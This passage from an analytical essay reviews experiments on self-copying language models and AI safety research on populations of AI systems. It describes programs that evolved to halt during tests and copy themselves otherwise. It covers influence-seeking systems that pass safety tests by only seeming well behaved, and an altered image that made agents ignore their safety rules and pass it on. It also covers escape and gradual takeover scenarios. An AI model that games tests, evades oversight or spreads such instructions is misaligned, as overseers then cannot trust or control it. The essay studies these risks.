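offspring. The box then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring. The ancestor, with $C=15.6$, had 24 offspring, of which one or two were exact copies. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact. An organism with 25 offspring would then leave 23 exact copies.

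Two mutations produced most of this improvement. Each deleted a line break and so disabled two settings. One made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working organisms in the last generation had inherited both. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 working organisms in each of generations 1 to 3.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to train their models. A mutant that barely trained its model won 99 of the 100 places as a parent. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct one generation later. This was an extreme case of the mismatch in Harris's model, because the organism with the best score had the worst descendants.

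### What a lineage keeps and what it loses

Hintze then followed three single lineages, each carrying a different kind of extra content:

| Content | Did selection act on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short story, stored as comments | No | Lost 40% of its length within 300 steps |
| 100 facts that the model could answer questions about | No | 26 of the lines mutated within 300 steps, and the model then answered 84 questions |
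| A controller for a simple game | Yes | Rose from 47.5% to a perfect score in 107 steps |

In the first two lineages, selection favored models that copied accurately and used little computation. The lineage with the story cut the computation needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold. It did so partly by losing the attention layer, a standard component of modern language models, which it did not need to recite one text. Tierra's programs had also shrunk when shorter ones could copy themselves sooner.

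The game required catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A blind spot made the two look alike at a glance, so a player without memory could score at most 77.5%. The lineage found a perfect controller in 75 minutes on one graphics processor. It could do this because its genome included a routine that varied the controller's 64 letters and left the reproductive code alone. However, the same search adapted just as fast when Hintze ran it without a language model. The language model copied the controller and supplied variations, but contributed no insight into the game.

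The drift may matter more for safety than the adaptation. The story and the facts decayed because nothing preserved them, even though nothing selected against them. A rule to behave well would presumably decay the same way unless following it helped the replicator reproduce. That supports the old worry that a good goal in the first machine might not last in its descendants.

### Why selection favours perfect copying

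Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so an organism that makes fewer errors usually leaves more working offspring. Suppose two lines are otherwise equal, but one copies itself perfectly and the other produces dead offspring with probability $u$. The perfect copiers gain on the others by a factor of $1/(1-u)$ per generation. For Hintze's first replicator, $u$ was 17/60 and the factor is about 1.4. Perfect copiers that began as 1% of the population would be half of it after

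$$n=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(60/43)}\approx14$$

generations. To keep up, the error-prone line would have to find an improvement worth 40% more offspring, and find it soon.

Natural selection lowers mutation rates in living things too, but never to zero, partly because perfect accuracy would take too many resources. Programs don't have this limit, and Hintze saw some replicators reach a mutation rate of zero in an experiment that reversed the earlier arrangement. The organism inherited its parent's weights, and the text those weights produced was a program that copied the weights with small random changes. The text also contained a controller for the block game, and organisms with better controllers had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had 10,761 weights, which gives the averages in the second column. The ancestor scored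 50%.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Average changes per copy | Average score at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 75 populations died out and 12 stopped changing |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 59% | 12 populations died out, and 26% of organisms still worked |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 60% | 61% of organisms still worked |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 75% of organisms still worked |

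The populations that died out accumulated damage faster than selection removed it. In the 12 that stopped changing, a mutation had disabled the line that altered the weights by turning most of it into a comment, so every copy was exact. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, but all 80 populations he ran under that rule died out.

Hintze concludes that evolution among self-copying models may limit itself. This is convincing where the surroundings stay the same, as they did in the block game, but less so where people are hunting down the copies, because a program that never changes is easiest for antivirus software to recognise. There, a line that varied a few exposed features and protected the rest could do better than a perfect copier. Hintze points out that some disease-causing bacteria vary in this way, and his own successful game-playing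 lineage did too. Perfect copying also prevents only accidental change, so a capable model could still redesign its successor on purpose, as in Farmer and Belin's giraffe example.

### Teaching a child

All these replicators knew little besides their own genomes. A useful language model knows far more than it could write down in one text, so a child trained from scratch has to learn from what its parent writes. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took

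$$6\times(0.6\times10^{9})\times(36\times10^{12})\approx1.3\times10^{23}$$

operations, far beyond the means of a hobbyist or a small research group. Hintze instead had the parent generate up to about two billion tokens of text, and trained a new model on them to match the parent's predictions. The child also practised reciting the genome.

It learned the genome well. In one test, 13 of 16 genomes written by the most thoroughly trained child worked, and 11 were exact. It learned much less of what its parent knew:

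| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming attempts passed | 81% | 39% |
| Medium programming attempts passed | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming attempts passed | 34% | 0% |

The child answered half of the questions on which the parent had been surest, but only a quarter of the rest. Population genetics suggests why. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that a simple learner retrained on its parent's output loses knowledge just as a small population loses rare genes by chance. An item that turns up with probability $p$ in each sample appears at least once in $m$ samples with probability

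$$1-e^{-mp}.$$

Two billion tokens make about two million of Hintze's samples. Something that occurs in one in a million of the parent model's samples has an 86% chance of appearing in a set that size, but something that occurs in one in ten million has only an 18% chance. A child model trained on a set without the item is unlikely to pass it on to the next generation.

Hintze therefore expects each generation to lose more. But he measured only the first generation, and *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) found that a small pretrained model lost more than chance predicts at the first copy and less afterwards. Hintze also assumes that the lineage gets no fresh human text, but a replicator with internet access could download plenty. Gilestro finds that even a little real data in each generation preserves much of a lineage's diversity, although preserving rare items takes far more.

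Training would still take a long time with fresh text. A child trained on two billion tokens takes two or three days on a single processor. Hintze estimates that a better one, trained on ten billion, would take 10 to 16 days, and that 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. An amateur or an escaped model with a few machines therefore could not practically train an evolving population, but a company could train all 100 children in about ten days on 100 data-centre chips. However, Qwen3-0.6B is too small to write a replicator. The smallest model that wrote one is 45 times as large, so by the same arithmetic each of its children would take at least 450 days on one such chip, and would probably need more text.

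The one grandchild that Hintze trained in this experiment, whose genome specified only 100 million tokens of training, also had no working offspring. His evidence for long lineages therefore comes entirely from tiny models.

### Which dangers the replicators support

Exact copying fits the agent-centred account best. Omohundro's machine protects its goal from change, so it has reason to make identical copies and to avoid descendants that might have different goals. Hintze uses similar reasoning in a closing note to any AI that reads his paper, asking it not to make itself evolve because after enough generations its descendants would no longer be the same AI. If capable models reason like this and control their own copying, they might spread widely without evolving. People would then face many copies of one system with the same faults, so a defence that worked against one copy would probably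 work against the rest.

The small replicators suggest a different danger, closer to that of an evolving computer virus than that of a superintelligence. Hintze thinks that a replicator selected for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks could already be built. His organisms meet four of the five conditions that Rana and Singh proposed as warning signs, and the box keeps them from meeting the fifth, acting on outside systems. Unlike an ordinary virus, they would still need machines that could train their offspring.

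Neither kind supports Müller and colleagues' fear that capable AI could evolve beyond human control. The most likely route to that is one Hintze describes but did not test, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on a collection of texts that the copy inherits and edits. The copy would keep its parent's knowledge with a small fraction of the effort that teaching takes. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and says that it would not be Darwinian evolution. But his own definition requires only the Darwinian conditions, and a lineage of such models could meet all of them. People already do something similar. Gilestro notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than three million models by 2026, most of them modified or combined versions of a few originals. People still do the copying and choosing there, as in the breeder scenario.

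Experiments on tiny models in a box cannot show what a capable model would do with this method. Hintze's organisms could not plan, notice that they were in a box or deliberately improve their successors, and no owner was trying to delete them. Someone also had to design their first ancestor. In Richards (2026), *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, self-copying programs did emerge from random code and also evolved to solve mathematical problems, but they were only 32 bytes long and did not have to train a neural network. When computing was penalized, some of them evolved to halt early during tests and keep copying themselves at other times, much like Ofria's organisms.

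## How AI safety researchers came to model populations of AI systems

Hintze's replicators competed inside a sealed box. AI safety researchers have also begun to study populations, but usually of AI systems that companies deploy and that need not reproduce. Four texts published between 2019 and 2025 were the main steps in this work, and only the latest cites artificial life research.

### Patterns that seek influence

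Christiano (2019), who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, describes two routes to an AI catastrophe in *What failure looks like*. Neither begins with one malicious machine taking its makers by surprise, which he argues is unlikely.

The first starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevention, but a police force can reduce reports by discouraging complaints. As institutions hand more decisions to systems trained on such measures, results drift away from what people wanted, and there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

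The second route is closer to artificial life. Christiano writes that training, "like competitive economies or natural ecosystems", can produce patterns that try to expand their own influence. It could happen as follows:

1. Training tries a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
2. A system that wants influence scores well, because people deploy and trust systems with good scores.
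3. Tests for good behaviour then favour any system that seems well behaved, whatever it wants.
4. Society comes to depend on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. They then have more to gain from seizing influence than from cooperating, and a war or cyberattack sets off the collapse.

The third step resembles Ofria's test, in which organisms survived if they paused replication while he measured them. It also anticipates Müller and colleagues' argument that imperfect control selects for escape. Christiano admits he does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right behaviour before seeking influence became sophisticated enough to help it.

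Like Omohundro's chess robot, each influence-seeker has a goal and plans ahead. The main change is that there are many of them. Christiano thinks the danger is the same whether they arise inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents.

### Processes that no single agent drives

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) described a danger that does not require any agent to seek influence. He was concerned with processes that continue regardless of which people or machines carry out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

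Critch's main example is a "production web". In this scenario, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until together they can run without people. They eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not. Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce remains.

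In a simple example of this pressure, ten firms each sell a million units a year at $100. Each unit costs $95 to make, including $40 in wages. New software can do all the staff's work for $10 a unit, which lowers the cost per unit to $65.

| Stage | Price | Profit per unit with staff | Profit per unit with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm has automated | $100 | $5 | – |
| One firm automates and cuts its price | $90 | −$5 | $25 |
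| Nine firms have automated and compete on price | $70 | −$25 | $5 |

Once the tenth firm automates or closes, the survivors earn the same $5 a unit as at the start. Customers pay $30 less, and $400 million a year in wages has disappeared. No firm intended this, and persuading one to keep its staff would only have ruined that firm.

Ordinary automation has often worked this way, and displaced workers have found other jobs. Critch's story requires machines that can do those other jobs too. It also requires people to lose control of the companies, which the example does not show.

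Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says in a comment posted as tkgilbert that market structure matters more in this case than the choices of particular firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies, unions and effective regulators. These are also places to intervene. A rule requiring all ten firms to keep some staff would raise costs for all of them and put none at a disadvantage, as long as no firm outside the rule could undercut them. Critch accepts that giving each AI system better aims would also help, and sees the two approaches as complementary.

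### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain how people who lose their jobs to machines could also lose control of their society. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms have a reason to make those things. If machines do the work, firms have less reason to do so, even if every machine follows its instructions.

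Governments face a similar change. A state that needs its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to educate them and listen to them, while a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to do either. If people who lost their wages turned to the state for support, they would depend more on a government that needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because a remedy for the economic problem makes people more vulnerable to a political failure.

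Kulveit and colleagues explicitly describe culture as an evolutionary process. Ideas spread and compete, and until now they have needed human hosts, so an idea that destroyed its hosts tended to disappear with them. AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on. Their example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

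Sydney shows that a trait can pass between models that share no code, but it is a weak example of culture spreading independently of humans, because people shared the conversations for their own amusement.

In the milder case, people could grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the more severe case, machines could outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Either way people become unnecessary, whereas in Rainey's mergers they remain essential but subordinate.

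Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that obedient machines would not be enough to keep institutions responsive to people. Their claim that people's loss of power would be effectively permanent is harder to establish. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption needs defending because firms lose sales when their customers lose their wages, which could slow the investment that drives automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect spending by and for AI systems to replace much of the lost demand, but they do not show that this would happen in time.

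They propose measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems can own. They also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and machines responsive to human values. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work would have to happen after AI is built, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

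### Experiments with many agents

A month after *Gradual Disempowerment*, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a broader survey. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, leave out any danger that a single system could cause in much the same way. They identify three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together.
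- Conflict, in which agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse than one they could all have preferred.
- Collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One copy was trained on American rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each copy had learned a sensible rule, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

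Small errors can also accumulate as information passes between systems. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles again and again in different styles. At first, the model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the text, but after eight rewrites it could answer fewer than 60%. If each rewrite preserves a fraction $r$ of the answers, then

$$0.96\,r^8=0.60,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx0.94.$$

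A loss of about 6% per rewrite might seem tolerable to someone who checked only one.

Malicious instructions can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which one altered image made an AI agent ignore its safety rules and pass the image on. In simulations with up to a million agents, the time needed to infect them all grew only with the logarithm of their number. If the number of infected agents doubled every round, one would become about a million in 20 rounds ($2^{20}$ is about 1.05 million). Like Tierra's parasites, the image can spread without having a goal as long as its hosts copy it.

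Hammond and colleagues also discuss selection among agents. They report a 2024 experiment in which the same selection process had very different results depending on the language model. The models played a game that rewarded cooperation, and each generation could inherit successful strategies from the one before. Populations of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while Google's Gemini often fell below 60%.

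Pilgrim and colleagues' 2026 market experiment varied the market's rules while keeping the model the same. Accuracy collapsed in markets that charged agents for writing but not for mistakes. The experiment is weaker evidence about large societies of agents, because each population had only 20 agents, and they answered arithmetic problems rather than dealing with one another.

The evidence is thinnest for what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, in which a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. Termites build mounds that no single termite could plan. By analogy, separate programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design a weapon. Hammond and colleagues say they know of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

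Policy proposals have started to treat AI systems as populations too. The Australian government funded *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which follows up earlier work on analysing such risks. In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania argued in 2026 for "steering evolution" as well as aligning goals. He suggests limits on how fast software may replicate, modelled on the number epidemiologists use to judge outbreaks. These limits would be numerical, unlike Rana and Singh's yes-or-no conditions. He also proposes biosafety levels for software and a public register of weaknesses in self-modifying code.

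### Where the ideas came from

The four main texts give fairly clear accounts of their sources:

| Text | Sources it credits | Artificial life sources |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | None in detail, but he says that none of the concerns are new | None |
| Critch, 2021 | Writing on runaway economies and industrial accidents, sociology, research on agents that learn together | None |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Christiano, Critch, Hendrycks, economics, theories of cultural evolution | None |
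| Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Mainly game theory, complex systems and computer security | Several |

When defining selection pressures, Hammond and colleagues cite *Open problems in artificial life*, a 2000 paper by Bedau, Ray, Packard, Ikegami and others. They also cite Clune's work on AI-generating algorithms, the 2017 essay by Stanley and colleagues, and a paper that Hintze co-wrote on simulating the evolution of strategies. Joel Lehman advised Hammond and colleagues, and Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis, who helped write the formal definition of open-endedness, contributed to their work.

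This link came late and had limited influence on the argument. The definition of selection pressures cites a philosopher of biology as well as the artificial life paper, and it could have come from almost any account of evolution. The three kinds of failure come from game theory.

Critch's account also suggests that safety researchers came to model populations of AI systems largely without drawing on artificial life. In 2021, he complained that hardly anyone thought technically about both existential risk from AI and processes without a responsible agent. He hoped that researchers who train many agents together would fill the gap, and did not mention artificial life.

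One of Critch's stories nevertheless comes close to Farmer and Belin's warning. In it, automated companies build factories that each build five more factories a day. If none stopped, one factory would become $6^8$, or about 1.7 million, in eight days. Critch compares the factories to "gray goo", self-copying machines too small to see. That phrase comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and Drexler spoke at the first artificial life workshop. The two fields therefore shared a source, which could explain the resemblance even if neither borrowed from the other.

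Even without a citation, one field may have influenced the other through conversation. Jan Kulveit contributed to both of the 2025 texts, and his co-author Nora Ammann had attended an artificial life conference two years earlier, but neither fact shows that an idea passed from one field to the other.

### AI risk at the artificial life conferences

Emily Dardaman, who studied human-AI collaboration at a consulting firm's research institute, reported that Ammann was there. Her account, *Controlling creations* (Dardaman, 2023), describes the last day of ALIFE 2023 in Sapporo, Japan, where she spoke on the closing panel. The safety researcher John Wentworth was also there.

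Dardaman quoted Farmer and Belin's warning 33 years after they wrote it. She thought people at the conference were racing to evolve a "super-life" with agency and autonomy, and were "not talking much" about keeping it under control. She called on the community to work on aligning artificial life, and suggested that its members' knowledge of cooperation in uncertain, changing systems would be useful.

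Dardaman's impression is informative, but she was one visitor and does not estimate how many other attendees shared her concern. Ikegami chose the gap between industry and research as the panel's topic. The novelist Ted Chiang and the neuroscientist Anil Seth held a public conversation mainly about whether machines could be conscious, and more than 700 people watched it online.

The artificial life community had addressed AI safety. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman presented their questions about safe open-ended AI at its 2020 conference, and its journal published the collection of surprises from digital evolution that year. In 2024 the journal published Harvey's argument that robots have no motives, and in 2026 Hintze submitted his work on self-replicating models to it.

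A few papers and a panel show that individual members of the field have taken part in the debate. They cannot show what most of the field believes, especially when the organisers of the 2025 conference expected more than 400 people. Safety researchers have also attended the field's conferences.

### What each system wants

Many safety researchers still think the single system is the right place to start. Christiano questioned Critch's production web, asking why an AI manager that really served its company's shareholders would let them starve. He thought the story works only if the managers are already misaligned, and that aligning them would prevent most of the harm.

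Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might meet its AI manager regularly at first, then cut back on meetings because rivals were moving faster. Every board might wish the others would slow down, but any board that slowed down alone would fall behind. Christiano answered that a manager that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is a standard example of misalignment.

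They also disagreed about how many resources it takes to look after people. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023) describes two hypothetical states run by AI. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasures, while the other spends less on people and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may eventually take over the first.

How quickly that happens depends on the difference in spending. Suppose the generous state reinvests 95% of its output and its rival 99%, and each grows in proportion to what it reinvests. When the rival has grown 10,000-fold, the generous state has grown

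$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99}\approx6{,}900\text{-fold}.$$

It has lost about 31% of its size relative to its rival, but the 5% it spends on its people is now about 345 times its entire original output. Christiano used a similar comparison to argue that competition would erode human values very slowly.

This is a strong reply to the claim that competition must eliminate any system that supports people. But it assumes that the stronger state does not attack and that its rival's people keep their rights to what the machines produce. Kulveit and colleagues especially doubt the second assumption. The calculation also covers the cost of supporting people, which may be small, not the cost of employing them. In the example of the ten firms, keeping staff cost the last firm $25 on every $70 sale. Companies could therefore replace nearly all their workers and still provide for them generously, if the owners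 or the law required it.

Another objection is that a population of copies may amount to one agent. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running copies. If those copies have the same goals and can predict one another's choices, they might coordinate without exchanging messages, and people would face something close to Bostrom's singleton.

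Even copies that do not coordinate can fail together. Suppose a thousand agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, about ten fail each day, and the number almost never exceeds 30. If they are identical copies that fail under the same conditions, the average is still ten a day, but usually none fails, and on about one day in a hundred all of them do.

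Competition could also make a varied population more uniform. One founder's descendants took over most of Pilgrim and colleagues' populations where writing cost money.

Models with a shared origin can still behave differently. The two drivers that blocked the ambulance began as the same model, but different training made them incompatible. Copies that work for rival companies will also have different instructions. Whether they act as one agent depends on whether a common aim outweighs those instructions, and researchers can only find that out by studying the individual model's aims.
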